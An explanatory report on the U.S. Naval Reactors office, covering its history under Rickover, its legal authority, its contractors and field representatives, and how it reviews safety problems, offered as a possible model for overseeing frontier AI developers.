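# Naval Reactors as a Model for Overseeing Secret, High-Consequence Technology

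## What is Naval Reactors?

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for every nuclear reactor in the Navy's ships, from first design studies to disposal of the used fuel. It is part of both the Navy command that builds and maintains ships and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. One admiral heads both the Navy and civilian sides, and William Houston has held the position since January 2024. The office runs the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. *Powering the Navy*, a public overview from NNSA, lists laboratories, contractors, shipyards and schools as parts of that program along with the ships. A 1982 presidential order, which Congress later wrote into law, sets out the office's responsibilities.

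### How a ship's reactor works

A naval reactor supplies the heat for a steam engine. Uranium atoms in the reactor's core give off heat as they split, a process called fission. Pumps push water past the core through a closed loop of pipe, under enough pressure that the water cannot boil. The hot water then flows through steam generators, where its heat passes through a watertight boundary to water in a second loop, which boils because it is at lower pressure. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propellers and another to make the ship's electricity. It then condenses, and feed pumps return the water to the steam generators. Engineers call this design a pressurized-water reactor.

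The Navy wanted nuclear propulsion because no step in the process needs air. A submerged diesel submarine runs on batteries that last several hours before it has to surface or raise a snorkel to run its engines. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged for about as long as its food lasts. It also seldom needs refueling. The first submarine core could power a ship for about 62,000 miles, and present cores can do so for over a million, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's handbook, known as the Gray Book (2025). The core of a Virginia-class attack submarine should last all 33 years of the ship's planned life.

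Fission also leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, and these are the main danger to anyone nearby. According to the official annual report *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), radioactive material could escape in an accident only if the fuel elements melted and the welded boundary around the reactor system ruptured. In mid-ocean, this would mostly endanger the crew, but in port it could also expose people on shore to radiation. American nuclear ships have home ports in several states, in Guam and at Yokosuka in Japan, and they call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies. An accident in one of those harbors would also give host governments a reason to turn the next ship away.

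Naval Reactors plans for such an accident but calls it highly unlikely. It holds periodic exercises with Guam and every state where the ships have a home port. The Navy also runs a yearly drill with the Japanese authorities, one of which simulated an earthquake. The office maintains that local governments' existing plans for chemical spills and earthquakes would be enough to protect the public. It is judging its own reactors, and residents of home ports such as Norfolk and Yokosuka have little means of checking that judgment.

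### From Oak Ridge to *Nautilus*

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build a reactor on its own. That year the Navy sent a handful of officers and civilians to the commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn the technology. They included Captain Hyman G. Rickover of the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels.

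Physicists understood the theory of nuclear power well enough by then, but nobody had built a plant that could drive a ship. The United States had a few reactors for making bomb material and a few for research, and none of them produced usable power. A submarine plant needed new materials and new ways of making parts. It also had to fit inside a hull, work under deep-sea pressure and be run by sailors who were not scientists.

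Rickover went back to Washington and argued for a naval program at every opportunity. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside the Bureau of Ships and made him its head. By 1949 he had also brokered an agreement between the Navy and the commission, and he held a post in each. Today's office has its dual position because of that arrangement. The commission was abolished in the 1970s, and its share of the program passed to what became the Department of Energy, then in 2000 to NNSA. The office kept its basic organization through each move.

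Rickover pursued two reactor designs. He contracted with Westinghouse to develop a pressurized-water reactor at Bettis, a new laboratory near Pittsburgh, and with General Electric to find out whether a liquid-metal-cooled reactor under development at the Knolls laboratory in New York would suit a ship. His engineers oversaw full-size prototypes of the submarine plants. USS *Nautilus* went to sea with the pressurized-water plant in January 1955, less than seven years after the branch opened. USS *Seawolf* followed in 1957 with a liquid-metal-cooled plant. *Seawolf* ran successfully until its first refueling, but the experience led the Navy to prefer water, which has cooled the reactors of every later American nuclear warship.

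The same group also helped develop civilian nuclear power. Shippingport, the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the United States, began operating in 1957 with technology derived from naval reactors and developed under Rickover's leadership. Houston (2026), in *Access anywhere, anytime*, credits the naval program with launching the civilian industry. He is writing about his own office, but Shippingport does link the two directly. Rickover stayed in charge for more than 33 years, until 1982.

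### Who does what today

Engineers at Naval Reactors' Washington headquarters write the standards and specifications for all the program's work and make the major technical decisions on design, procurement, operations, maintenance, training and logistics. Naval Reactors also employs on-site representatives at contractor sites and shipyards. At the laboratory sites, these representatives staff field offices that report directly to headquarters (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*).

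Most people in the program are not employed by Naval Reactors itself. The government owns the four sites of the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, and a private company, Fluor Marine Propulsion, runs them under contract as what the Gray Book calls a "prime contractor". Bettis and Knolls do research and development and support the reactors already at sea. The Kesselring Site, also in New York, has a working propulsion plant on land, where engineers test new designs before they go into ships and where sailors train. The Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho receives used fuel, examines it for unexpected corrosion, wear or structural defects, and prepares it for long-term storage. The fuel's designers, at the other laboratories, use the findings to check the models they used to predict how a core would age.

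A second prime contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, helps design major components, buys them, controls their quality and delivers them for installation. Privately owned suppliers manufacture the components, and many have served the program for decades. Heavy components take four to eight years of machining, welding, heat treatment and testing. The standards are stricter than for civilian reactors because a warship's plant has to survive battle shock, run quietly, change power quickly and often, and sit close to the crew's bunks.

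Two private shipyards build all the nuclear ships: Electric Boat in Groton, Connecticut, and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia. The four public yards that overhaul, repair, refuel and deactivate them are Norfolk in Virginia, Portsmouth in Maine, Puget Sound in Washington State and Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Naval bases and repair ships known as tenders maintain the fleet between yard visits.

Students learn the theory at the schools in Charleston, South Carolina, then train on a working reactor, either at Kesselring or aboard retired submarines moored in Charleston. Every operator has to qualify on a working plant before their first tour at sea.

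The office also handles disposal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes Naval Reactors as responsible for cleaning up the contamination that the program has caused at Energy Department sites. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that the program carries about $7 billion in environmental liabilities. He also reported that an Energy Department cleanup office had finished removing the Idaho prototype that supported the development of *Nautilus*. That plant went from design to removal under one program.

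### How large it is

Official counts of the fleet disagree, even when the same office issues them. The Gray Book, which describes the fleet in December 2024, gives submarine totals between 66 and 68 on different pages. Mueller and colleagues count ships in operation at the end of 2025. Naval Reactors' latest budget request to Congress, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, counts the plants that the office expects to support from fiscal 2028 to 2031.

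| Count | Submarines | Aircraft carriers | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, December 2024 | 66 to 68 | 11 | 97 |
| Mueller and colleagues, end of 2025 | 69 | 12 | not stated |
| Naval Reactors, plan for fiscal 2028–2031 | 66 | 11 | 96 |

The twelfth carrier may be *John F. Kennedy*, which was on builder's trials early in 2026, when Houston said it would soon be delivered. The environmental report lists three training ships in operation at the end of 2025, but the occupational safety report, also from May 2026, notes that one of the three has recently shut down and no longer takes students. By any of these counts, there are somewhat under a hundred reactors, most of them in submarines. Nuclear-powered ships make up over 35 percent of the Navy's major combatants by the budget request's definition, and nearly half by the Gray Book's.

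The most recent figure for the laboratories' combined staff is over 8,000, from Mueller and colleagues' report on 2025. The six shipyards had about 70,000 employees as of December 2024, according to the Gray Book. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's undated web page, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, lists 50,000, but that number is probably older, since the page cites "nearly seven decades" of experience and the Gray Book cites more than 75 years. Both figures are totals for the yards and don't show how many employees work on reactors. The schools and prototypes had trained over 158,000 operators by December 2024, counting from the first crew of *Nautilus* in 1952.

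The government's own staff is far smaller by comparison. The budget request provides for 246 full-time federal employees at headquarters and the laboratory field office in fiscal 2027, up from an average of 230 in fiscal 2025. That is roughly one for every 33 people at the laboratories, not counting federal staff paid by the Navy. Naval Reactors asks for $2.39 billion from the Energy Department's budget, 12 percent more than the year before. About 3 percent of that would go to the federal staff who direct the program and their expenses. The largest single item, $692 million, is for a new building in Idaho to handle used fuel.

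Public information about Naval Reactors has been uneven. The *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025), a catalog entry by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group of program alumni and supporters, records that no Gray Book came out from 2021 to 2024. The office's fullest public description of itself therefore went four years without an update, though the gap does not prove that anyone meant to hide anything.

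### An office that directs the work

Three features of Naval Reactors affect whether it could serve as a model elsewhere: classification, expertise and direct authority. The law restricts much of the program's information to people who have a security clearance and need the information. Even Britain, the closest U.S. ally in this field, receives naval reactor technology under a formal agreement, signed in 1958. The government employs engineers who can judge a reactor design without relying on the contractor's assessment. Laboratories and shipyards can propose solutions to major technical problems, but these engineers at headquarters make the decisions.

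Artificial intelligence has prompted the comparison. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so developers have to keep the weights secret as well as make the model safe. People disagree about oversight because the companies, under pressure to release, largely decide for themselves how much testing is enough, while an outside body would need access to confidential work and staff able to understand it.

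Governments more often handle that kind of problem with a regulator. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses and inspects reactors that other organizations design, own and run. It has asked for 2,606 staff in fiscal 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. Naval Reactors is much more directly involved with the equipment. Its headquarters sets the specification for a coolant pump, directs the contractor that buys the pump, and keeps its own staff at the shipyard where workers install it. Headquarters is also responsible for training the sailors who will operate the pump. It has no licensee to blame if the pump fails, but the people who decide whether the pump is safe also have to get the ship to sea.

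## What authority does it hold, and where does that authority come from?

Naval Reactors gets its legal authority from Executive Order 12344, which President Ronald Reagan signed on February 1, 1982, and from statutes that keep the order in force. Its power over private companies also depends on contracts. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the program's existing structure, policies and practices (Reagan Library, 1982), so most of the ten-section order describes what Hyman Rickover's office already did.

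### The director's position

The order puts the program's Navy and Energy Department units under one director. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, so a President can't give the job to an ally from outside the field. The order allows a civilian director, but every director so far has been an admiral.

The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy each appoint the director for their own department, with the President's approval. The term is eight years, and the secretaries can shorten or extend it only if both agree. So a Navy secretary who wants a submarine back at sea sooner can't remove the director alone. The protection is weaker against a President, who could press both secretaries to agree.

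In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer, and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. The order also gave the director direct access to the Secretary of Energy, although the director formally reported through an assistant secretary there. The director can therefore take a safety dispute to the top of either department, even if the officials in between would rather settle it themselves.

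### Responsibility from research to disposal

For each department, the order lists the stages in a propulsion plant's life, from research to "ultimate disposition", including design, procurement, construction, inspection, testing, overhaul, refueling and maintenance. The director is responsible for all of them, so if a design makes refueling difficult, the same office has to deal with the problem decades later.

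The director is also responsible for reactor safety and radiation control, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" to protect workers, operators, the public and the environment. Headquarters therefore writes and enforces the safety rules for reactors whose designs it has approved.

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's Gray Book calls all this "total responsibility", which is a little too broad. Mueller and colleagues' occupational safety report explains that other Navy organizations handle workplace hazards other than radiation at the shipyards. At its own laboratories, Naval Reactors is solely responsible for radiation and all other workplace hazards. It kept authority over its contractors' safety programs under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and it maintains that its requirements are at least as strict as those for commercial employers.

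The order also gives the director "assistance and concurrence" in the selection, training, qualification and assignment of the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants. Concurrence amounts to a veto. The Navy assigns a submarine's engineer officer, for example, but only with the director's agreement.

This power is worded more narrowly on the Navy side. For Energy, the clause covers "personnel" generally, which could include a contractor's employees at a laboratory, while for the Navy it covers only the director's own staff and government personnel. The order therefore seems to give the director no veto over who supervises reactor work at the two private shipyards, and any such power would have to come from a contract.

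### Why Rickover's departure led to the order

Rickover had managed without such an order. He already held both posts and had strong support in Congress, which kept him on active duty through two-year extensions. In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to retire him. The Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role* credits Navy Secretary John Lehman with finally firing him. It says the immediate causes were Rickover's feuds with contractors, his meddling in other Navy programs and his arbitrary treatment of officers.

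Admiral James Watkins described the handover from Rickover in a 1998 speech, the Naval Submarine League's *In Honor of Admiral Hyman George Rickover*. In the fall of 1981, when Watkins commanded the Pacific Fleet, the Chief of Naval Operations called him back to Washington to arrange it. He worked with Bill Wegner, Rickover's former deputy. They worried that officials would relax Rickover's standards after he left, and they knew that only a statute would protect the program permanently. But the administration had set Rickover's birthday in January as his retirement date, and Congress could not pass a law by then. As a first step, after consulting supportive members of Congress, Watkins and Wegner drafted a presidential order and a set of Defense Department directives.

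Rickover refused to discuss this with them because he thought doing so would look like consent to his removal. He was attacking the administration so fiercely that, as Watkins remembered it, officials were ready to sign almost anything to move the process along. Watkins told this story while praising his old boss at an anniversary celebration and may have embellished it, but the order's stated purpose supports his account of why he and Wegner wrote it. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a former commander of the Third Fleet, received his fourth star and took over as director in 1982, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2022).

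A later President could have revoked the order with a signature. Congress prevented that in a 1984 defense authorization act, which keeps the order in force until a later law changes it (the act's text and history appear in the U.S. Code). Former Naval Reactors staff had written the order, and another alumnus, Mel Greer, helped steer the legislation through as a member of the House Appropriations staff.

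### How the program kept its position inside NNSA

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 1999 and moved the Energy Department's half of the program into it. The director became one of NNSA's deputy administrators and now reports to the Secretary of Energy through the NNSA Administrator.

The law treats the head of Naval Reactors differently from the official in charge of nuclear weapons work, who is "subject to the authority, direction, and control of the Administrator" under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs*. Congress left that phrase out of the section on Naval Reactors and provided that the 1982 order stays in full effect despite anything else in the NNSA chapter, apart from the new reporting line.

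A second provision, the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security*, confirms the exception. It gives the Administrator authority over NNSA's budgets, contracts, staff and safety, but not over the functions that the order gives to Naval Reactors. The director therefore reports through an official who has no authority over the director's main work. The Administrator also cannot abolish a unit that Congress has established by law.

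Two recent official documents cite the same law for the 1999 provision on the director's place in NNSA, 50 U.S.C. 2406, but differ on the 1984 provision. The 2025 Gray Book cites 50 U.S.C. 2511, while Mueller and colleagues' May 2026 report cites 10 U.S.C. 6102. The newer citation is correct today. Congress repealed section 2511 on December 18, 2025, and restated it as section 6102, according to notes on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The director's powers stayed the same.

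A review now under way could test how much protection these laws give. In August 2026, the White House's *Rebuilding the United States Navy and America’s Shipbuilding Industrial Base* (2026) ordered the review of Naval Sea Systems Command, which includes Naval Reactors. President Trump asked for reforms that would hold the command's leaders accountable for how quickly they deliver ships and stop the command from repeatedly changing mature designs. The review is due within 120 days, by the end of 2026.

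The memorandum doesn't mention Naval Reactors, and it leaves powers granted by law intact. The director's term and responsibilities should therefore be safe unless Congress changes the law. A reorganization could still affect the staff and procedures around the office, and pressure for speed could affect the office through those changes.

### Four roles in one office

Naval Reactors acts as owner, customer, design authority and safety regulator, roles that other industries usually divide among organizations. Each role gives the office a different way to make a company comply.

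| Role | Main lever | Basis in the 1982 order | What a contract adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of laboratories and prototypes, for the government | Contract terms and fees | Direct supervision of the sites | Conditions for payment and renewal |
| Customer for reactors and components | Acceptance or refusal of work | Responsibility for procurement, inspection and testing | The right to reject work or require repairs |
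| Design authority | Specifications, and approval of any departure from them | Responsibility for design and specification | The company's duty to follow the specification |
| Safety regulator | Stop authority | Power to set and enforce safety standards | The company's duty to stop, and terms for the lost time |

Suppose a manufacturer finds a weld slightly outside the specification and asks to leave it as it is. As design authority, headquarters decides whether the weld is good enough. If it isn't, the program can refuse the component until the manufacturer repairs it. If the problem is bad management at a laboratory, the program can reduce the operating company's fee, where the contract allows it, or look for another company when the contract ends. If continuing would be dangerous, the program can halt the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a civilian plant to shut down,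 but it doesn't buy the plant's components or pay its operator.

The order doesn't mention fees or stop-work orders. It requires the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy to assign certain responsibilities to the director, and it places no duties directly on the program's prime contractors. It probably implies a power to stop unsafe work, because a power to enforce safety standards would mean little without one. But how a company must respond, and who pays for the delay, are matters for its contract.

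The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 adds some legal backing. Mueller and colleagues note that it made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for regulating safety in the activities the act covered, and that the commission applied its basic standards to all its contractors. The Energy Department inherited that responsibility, so Naval Reactors has more than a buyer's rights when it imposes a safety rule at a laboratory.

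Naval Reactors has less control over the private shipyards. The Navy buys the whole ship, including the reactor plant, and its shipbuilding offices negotiate the price. Naval Reactors can refuse to certify the plant, and a shipyard can't deliver a submarine without that certification. This is a strong power, but it is poorly suited to small problems. The office has more ways to reward or penalize the company that runs its laboratories.

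Powers that come from a contract are also less secure. A company can bargain over them or decline to bid, and they end with the contract. The director's responsibilities under the order continue no matter which company holds the contract.

### Should one office promote and police a technology?

The Atomic Energy Commission once combined similar roles in civilian nuclear power. It encouraged utilities to build reactors and also licensed them, and critics argued that it went easy on safety questions that might slow the industry. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to an agency that the Energy Department later absorbed.

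Naval Reactors went to the development side, and the new regulator did not license its reactors. Congress has since reinforced that separation by barring the government from spending money to have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license the Energy Department's defense facilities. PolicyRisk's *Restriction on Licensing Requirement for Certain Defense Activities and Facilities* (2026) reproduces the provision.

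The case for splitting the commission also applies to Naval Reactors. The admiral who has to get ships to sea also decides whether their reactors are safe, and every delay for safety makes the first job harder. Because one person does both jobs, people outside headquarters may never learn that the admiral had to choose between schedule and safety.

Rickover's conduct gives some support to critics of combined roles. The Navy charged him with accepting gratuities. He replied that he had never considered the items personal gifts and that no favor had affected his decisions (Los Angeles Times, 1986). His reputation for hounding shipbuilders makes the claim about his decisions plausible. The episode is weak evidence against combining roles, because an official who only regulated could also accept gifts. But contractors had more to gain from Rickover's goodwill than from an ordinary inspector's,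 because his office controlled so much of their work.

The main defense of giving Naval Reactors such broad authority is that safety improves when one office has to answer for everything. After an accident at a licensed plant, the operator can say it followed its license, and the regulator can blame the operator. Naval Reactors would have to account for the design, the components and the crew's training all at once. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes the personal accountability that Rickover instilled as still fundamental to the organization.

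The office would also bear much of the loss from an accident. An accident on one submarine could close foreign harbors to the whole nuclear fleet, so a director who wants ships at sea has a strong reason to keep their reactors safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, promoted civilian reactors that other organizations would mostly own and run.

This incentive works best against sudden, visible accidents. A director has less to lose from harm that appears slowly or that secrecy conceals. The Atomic Energy Commission also owned the plants that made material for nuclear weapons and oversaw their safety itself, yet Hanford, its plutonium site in Washington State, became one of the most contaminated places in the country. Combining the two roles therefore can't by itself explain a good safety record at Naval Reactors.

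Long tenure is meant to help with problems that develop slowly. A director who stays for eight years will have to live with many of the results of his decisions, while an officer in a two-year posting can leave a bad decision for the next person. Frank Bowman was director from 1996 to 2004, and Kirkland Donald from 2004 to 2012.

The director's eight-year term is still short compared with the life of a reactor. A Virginia-class core should last 33 years, and the new Columbia class should serve for more than 40 without refueling, so whoever approves a core will have left office long before it wears out. Directors may also leave before their term ends, as John Richardson did in 2015, when he became Chief of Naval Operations after less than three years.

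Long tenure can also hold a technology back. The Los Angeles Times retrospective on Rickover argued that the Soviet navy had taken the lead in most areas of nuclear submarine technology, with faster and deeper-diving boats. This criticism may be too harsh, because the United States kept its advantage in quieting and sonar, which matter a great deal for a vessel that has to hide. If the criticism is right, Rickover's office was too conservative, whereas critics of combined roles usually worry that an overseer will be too eager to approve new machines.

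Rickover was an unusual promoter of nuclear-powered ships because he had doubts about them. When he retired, he called them "a necessary evil" and suggested that he would sink them all. No law can make his successors share those doubts, although the order does require them to have technical experience.

The eight-year term and the two-secretary rule mainly protect a director who refuses pressure from above. They don't help if the director is the one in a hurry. Someone outside the office would then have to notice the problem, but much of the evidence would be classified.

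## What do its on-site representatives do?

Naval Reactors' director and headquarters engineers work in Washington, far from most of the welding, testing and reactor operation they direct. They rely on the on-site representatives in the field offices to tell them whether shipyards and contractors follow their instructions.

Much of the public detail about the on-site representatives comes from NASA (2003), in which the agency's safety staff studied the Navy's submarine programs to improve their own. Naval Reactors' head of reactor safety helped develop the description of the office and confirmed its accuracy, so it is partly the office's account of itself. The description is more than twenty years old, but the May 2026 occupational safety report by Mueller and colleagues shows that the basic arrangement survives, at least at the laboratories and training sites.

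### Where the field offices are

Every laboratory and training site in the program has an on-site field office, according to Mueller and colleagues. NASA also found field offices at the shipyards and other major sites. In 2003, about 240 people worked in the field offices and about 380 at headquarters. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories had around 70 representatives each, and the six shipyards had between 6 and 20 each.

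The two laboratories then employed about 5,500 people, or roughly 39 for each representative. Coverage was much thinner at the shipyards, where there might be a dozen representatives for thousands of workers, although only some of those workers worked on reactor plants. The numbers have probably changed since, because the laboratories have grown.

Senior engineers from headquarters run the field offices. They arrive knowing the program's requirements and the people who wrote them, and they often return to Washington to fill the top technical and management jobs. At the laboratories and training sites, each office also has people specifically responsible for worker safety.

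Suppliers are harder to watch. The program had more than 900 in 2003, and NASA counted 30 to 35 of them as critical. Naval Reactors officials acknowledged at the time that they learned of problems at a small valve maker more slowly than at a shipyard. For major components, the program depends partly on Bechtel Plant Machinery's quality control.

### Watching, auditing and stopping work

A representative's basic task is to watch people work and compare what they do with the written procedure. At a shipyard, that can mean a "monitoring watch", a two-hour observation of a single activity by the yard's workers or the ship's crew. At a laboratory, the field office follows tests daily, while headquarters engineers stay informed through calls, reports and visits.

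Headquarters approves almost every detail of the procedures, which gives representatives a definite standard to apply. Workers have to follow the procedures exactly. If a procedure doesn't match conditions, they are supposed to stop while engineers revise it. A worker who improvises has therefore made a reportable mistake, even if the result looks fine.

Audits add a slower and broader check. Before a shipyard audit, the yard assesses its own performance and the field office reviews that assessment. A headquarters team then inspects the work and judges whether the yard's assessment was honest and thorough. If the team finds a problem that the yard missed, it learns about the yard's managers as well as the work.

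Radiation drills follow the same pattern. The yard runs the drill and appoints its own monitors to write down mistakes, and the auditors check the monitors' notes against what they saw themselves. Naval Reactors sends the engineers responsible for the requirements rather than career auditors, partly so that the engineers can find out which of their rules work badly in practice.

Representatives also hear safety concerns from employees. Anyone at the laboratories and training sites can raise a concern with management or directly with the field office, and can stay anonymous. Field office or headquarters staff also sit on the board that investigates any serious accident at these sites.

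Naval Reactors also gives its representatives stop authority, the power to halt work until someone settles a safety question. In 2003, if a representative ordered operators to shut down a training reactor, they couldn't restart it until the director, an admiral, agreed. Someone first had to explain to the director what had gone wrong and why the correction was good enough. Representatives didn't need to involve the director in smaller matters, such as stopping a job because a worker had no safety harness.

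The remedy also depended on the cause. If workers had received the wrong procedure, the contractor could replace it and resume work fairly soon. Work that was poor overall called for broader corrections and usually a formal review of whether the people, equipment and procedures were ready.

Representatives seldom used their power to stop work. Officials said contractors usually stopped unsafe work themselves because they knew how seriously headquarters would take a representative's order. That is plausible, but stop orders would also be rare if representatives were reluctant to give them. Mueller and colleagues add that any laboratory employee can stop high-risk work, such as certain electrical jobs, over a safety concern, which should reduce the need for representatives to intervene there.

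### How news reaches the director

The head of each field office writes to the director every two weeks and talks privately with the director at least that often. The office's technical assistants and the prime contractors' general managers also write every two weeks, and many of the contractors' senior managers write every four weeks. A nuclear ship's commanding officer writes monthly while the ship is in maintenance and quarterly while it is operating.

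These letters overlap on purpose. A laboratory manager who leaves an embarrassing test result out of a letter has to assume the field office will report it. The writers must also discuss each issue with the responsible engineer at headquarters, so the director can ask that engineer about it right away. In 2003 the letters often led the director to demand more information or immediate action.

This arrangement puts a heavy load on the director. NASA counted about 40 direct reports, including section heads, field office heads and contractors. A director without technical training would struggle to tell which of their letters mattered. The letters are also internal, so outsiders can't judge how candid the writers are.

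Representatives can't watch everything, so Naval Reactors expects contractors and crews to report on themselves. Contractors are supposed to do the job as if no representative were present, while Naval Reactors keeps final responsibility for safety. Ships and training reactors must report deviations from normal operation, whether a person, a procedure or a machine caused them.

The crew or site that files a report also proposes how to prevent a repeat. It sorts the causes into four categories: procedures, material, personnel and design. Headquarters engineers then review the proposal, other sites receive the report so they can check for the same fault, and the director gets a copy.

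The best outside evidence on this system comes from a 1991 review by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which NASA summarizes. GAO's auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports that nine land-based prototype reactors had produced since they began operating. Most described minor events, such as blown fuses and loose wires, and the auditors found that the program had examined them thoroughly. This suggests that the prototypes' operators reported small faults, but we can't tell from this how many they left out or whether crews at sea were equally open.

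### Why it counts small mistakes

Naval Reactors grades operating problems by severity. Ordinary deficiencies are the least serious and the most common. Near misses are more serious and usually get a formal management review. Incidents are the most serious, and after one, the ship's commanding officer or the head of the site must write directly to the director. Headquarters gets involved in every incident and some near misses.

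The grading is based on the theory that serious accidents grow out of small errors that people have tolerated. Naval Reactors teaches this theory to future commanding officers in two lectures on radioactivity. The first covers megacuries, which are enormous amounts, and the second covers picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The officers are meant to conclude that a crew that controls picocuries will never have to deal with megacuries.

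The theory has limits. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery were reassured by falling injury rates before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. Those rates measured accidents to individual workers and showed little about the condition of the plant. Naval Reactors is better protected against that mistake because it also counts equipment faults, but it could still miss a design error that causes no small failures beforehand.

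The laboratories and training sites grade worker safety separately. A Level 1 incident could have caused serious harm but injured nobody badly enough to count in the official injury statistics. Examples include a fall of more than six feet and work on live electrical equipment without the required protection. Level 2 incidents have less potential for serious harm and include minor injuries and errors in controlling a job.

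Between 2021 and 2025, there were 36 to 51 Level 1 incidents a year. Mueller and colleagues describe a generally downward trend over nearly 20 years, but three of the five categories rose in 2025. Most incidents involving falls or work at height occurred among subcontractors' employees on building projects, and nearly all of these involved improper fall protection.

A higher number of reports can mean that work has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report problems. Naval Reactors reduces this ambiguity by using the same definitions at every site, but it can't remove it entirely because one category, "unsafe behaviors or conditions", depends on someone's judgment of how bad the result could have been.

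After an event at either level, the site's leaders hold a critique, a formal meeting to establish the facts, identify causes and choose corrections. Field office staff usually attend. The site then tracks each correction until it is complete, and senior headquarters staff and the director review the incident reports. NASA also describes a later check on whether the correction worked, which matters because staff can complete a new training course without changing how they do the job.

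People will report their own mistakes only if they trust the response. In a policy adopted in 2007, Naval Reactors attributes most unsafe acts to faults in the system and tells managers to focus on those faults and remove any fear of retaliation. Its representatives have to convince people that they can report mistakes without retaliation, while also writing to the admiral about what they see.

### An example: a valve fails its test

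Suppose a shipyard is about to install a valve in the pipes that carry water past the reactor core, and the valve leaks slightly more than its specification allows. The case and its shipyard details are invented, but the review at headquarters follows the process that NASA described in 2003.

A shipyard inspector finds a leak in a valve during a routine test. She records the measurement, tags the valve so nobody installs it, and tells her supervisor. In this example, installation is a hold point, a stage that work may not pass without the overseer's approval.

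In 2003, news of a problem on a ship normally went to shipyard managers, the field office, more than one person at headquarters, and probably a prime contractor. Naval Reactors encouraged people to try to be the first to report a problem, so no single manager could easily withhold the news.

The on-site representative goes to look at the valve. He checks that the test equipment was working and that the inspector's record matches the result. He also asks whether the yard has already installed other valves from the same batch. If the yard starts to install the valve anyway, he can order the workers to stop.

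The yard might repair or replace the valve to meet the specification, and the representative would then mainly need to confirm the new test. But a replacement could take months, and the yard may ask to use the valve as it is. This would depart from the specification, which in most cases requires formal written approval from headquarters. Officials said in 2003 that they usually refused such requests.

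Headquarters would first want a technical recommendation. Engineers at a laboratory write one without asking headquarters what answer it would like. If any of them disagree, the recommendation letter has to include their view and explain why the others rejected it.

The headquarters engineer responsible for that kind of valve then drafts a reply and circulates it. Specialists in materials, fluid systems and reactor safety might review it, along with the officer who manages the ship's project. Each reviewer has to agree with both the answer in their own field and the decision as a whole. The director receives a pink copy of the draft at the same time and can put the reply on hold. If the engineers can't agree, those who object write a dissent, and the director either decides or asks for more work.

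If headquarters refuses, the yard has to fix or replace the valve. If the engineers conclude that the leak limit was stricter than necessary, they are more likely to change the specification than to grant an exception. The yard and the field office would then check the valve against the new limit.

Headquarters can move faster when a ship at sea needs an answer. In 2003, engineers spent about 36 hours evaluating a suspect electrical circuit. They then restricted how crews could operate the plant and worked overtime on a permanent repair.

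The representative has seen the valve but can't approve it, because the leak limit may depend on an accident calculation he has never studied or on trouble with a similar valve in another class of ship. By 2003 the specifications drew on more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). Headquarters also has to consider whether several small departures from the specifications on the same ship could add up to a larger problem.

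Central approval also protects the representative from pressure. If he could grant exceptions to the specification, the shipyard would have a strong reason to press him for them whenever a ship was late. The drawback is delay, since a finished section of the ship may sit idle while engineers in Washington review a letter about one valve.

### The other Navy office at the shipyard

At the two private yards, the Navy has another resident overseer, the Supervisor of Shipbuilding. Both offices belong to Naval Sea Systems Command, whose *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2021) describes the supervisor's job. A supervisor administers the contract for the whole ship and makes sure that both the company and the government meet their obligations. Together, the supervisors at all the country's major shipbuilders authorize more than $14 billion a year in payments for work in progress.

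| | Naval Reactors field office | Supervisor of Shipbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The reactor plant | The whole ship and its contract |
| Reports to | Naval Reactors headquarters | The command's industrial operations directorate |
| Main powers | Stopping work and reporting directly to the director | Enforcing the contract and authorizing payments |

In the valve example, the supervisor would need to know who pays for the replacement and whether the ship will still arrive on time. The field office would need to know whether the valve is safe to use. One person could answer all these questions, but would be tempted to accept the valve to keep the ship on schedule.

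The supervisor's instructions emphasize cooperation more. NAVSEA tells supervisors to solve problems early, prevent claims by the contractor and avoid adversarial relationships. A supervisor's project officer may also report to the program manager, who is in charge of acquiring that class of ship. This makes sense for a contract that lasts years, but it places the officer close to the people with the most to lose from a delay.

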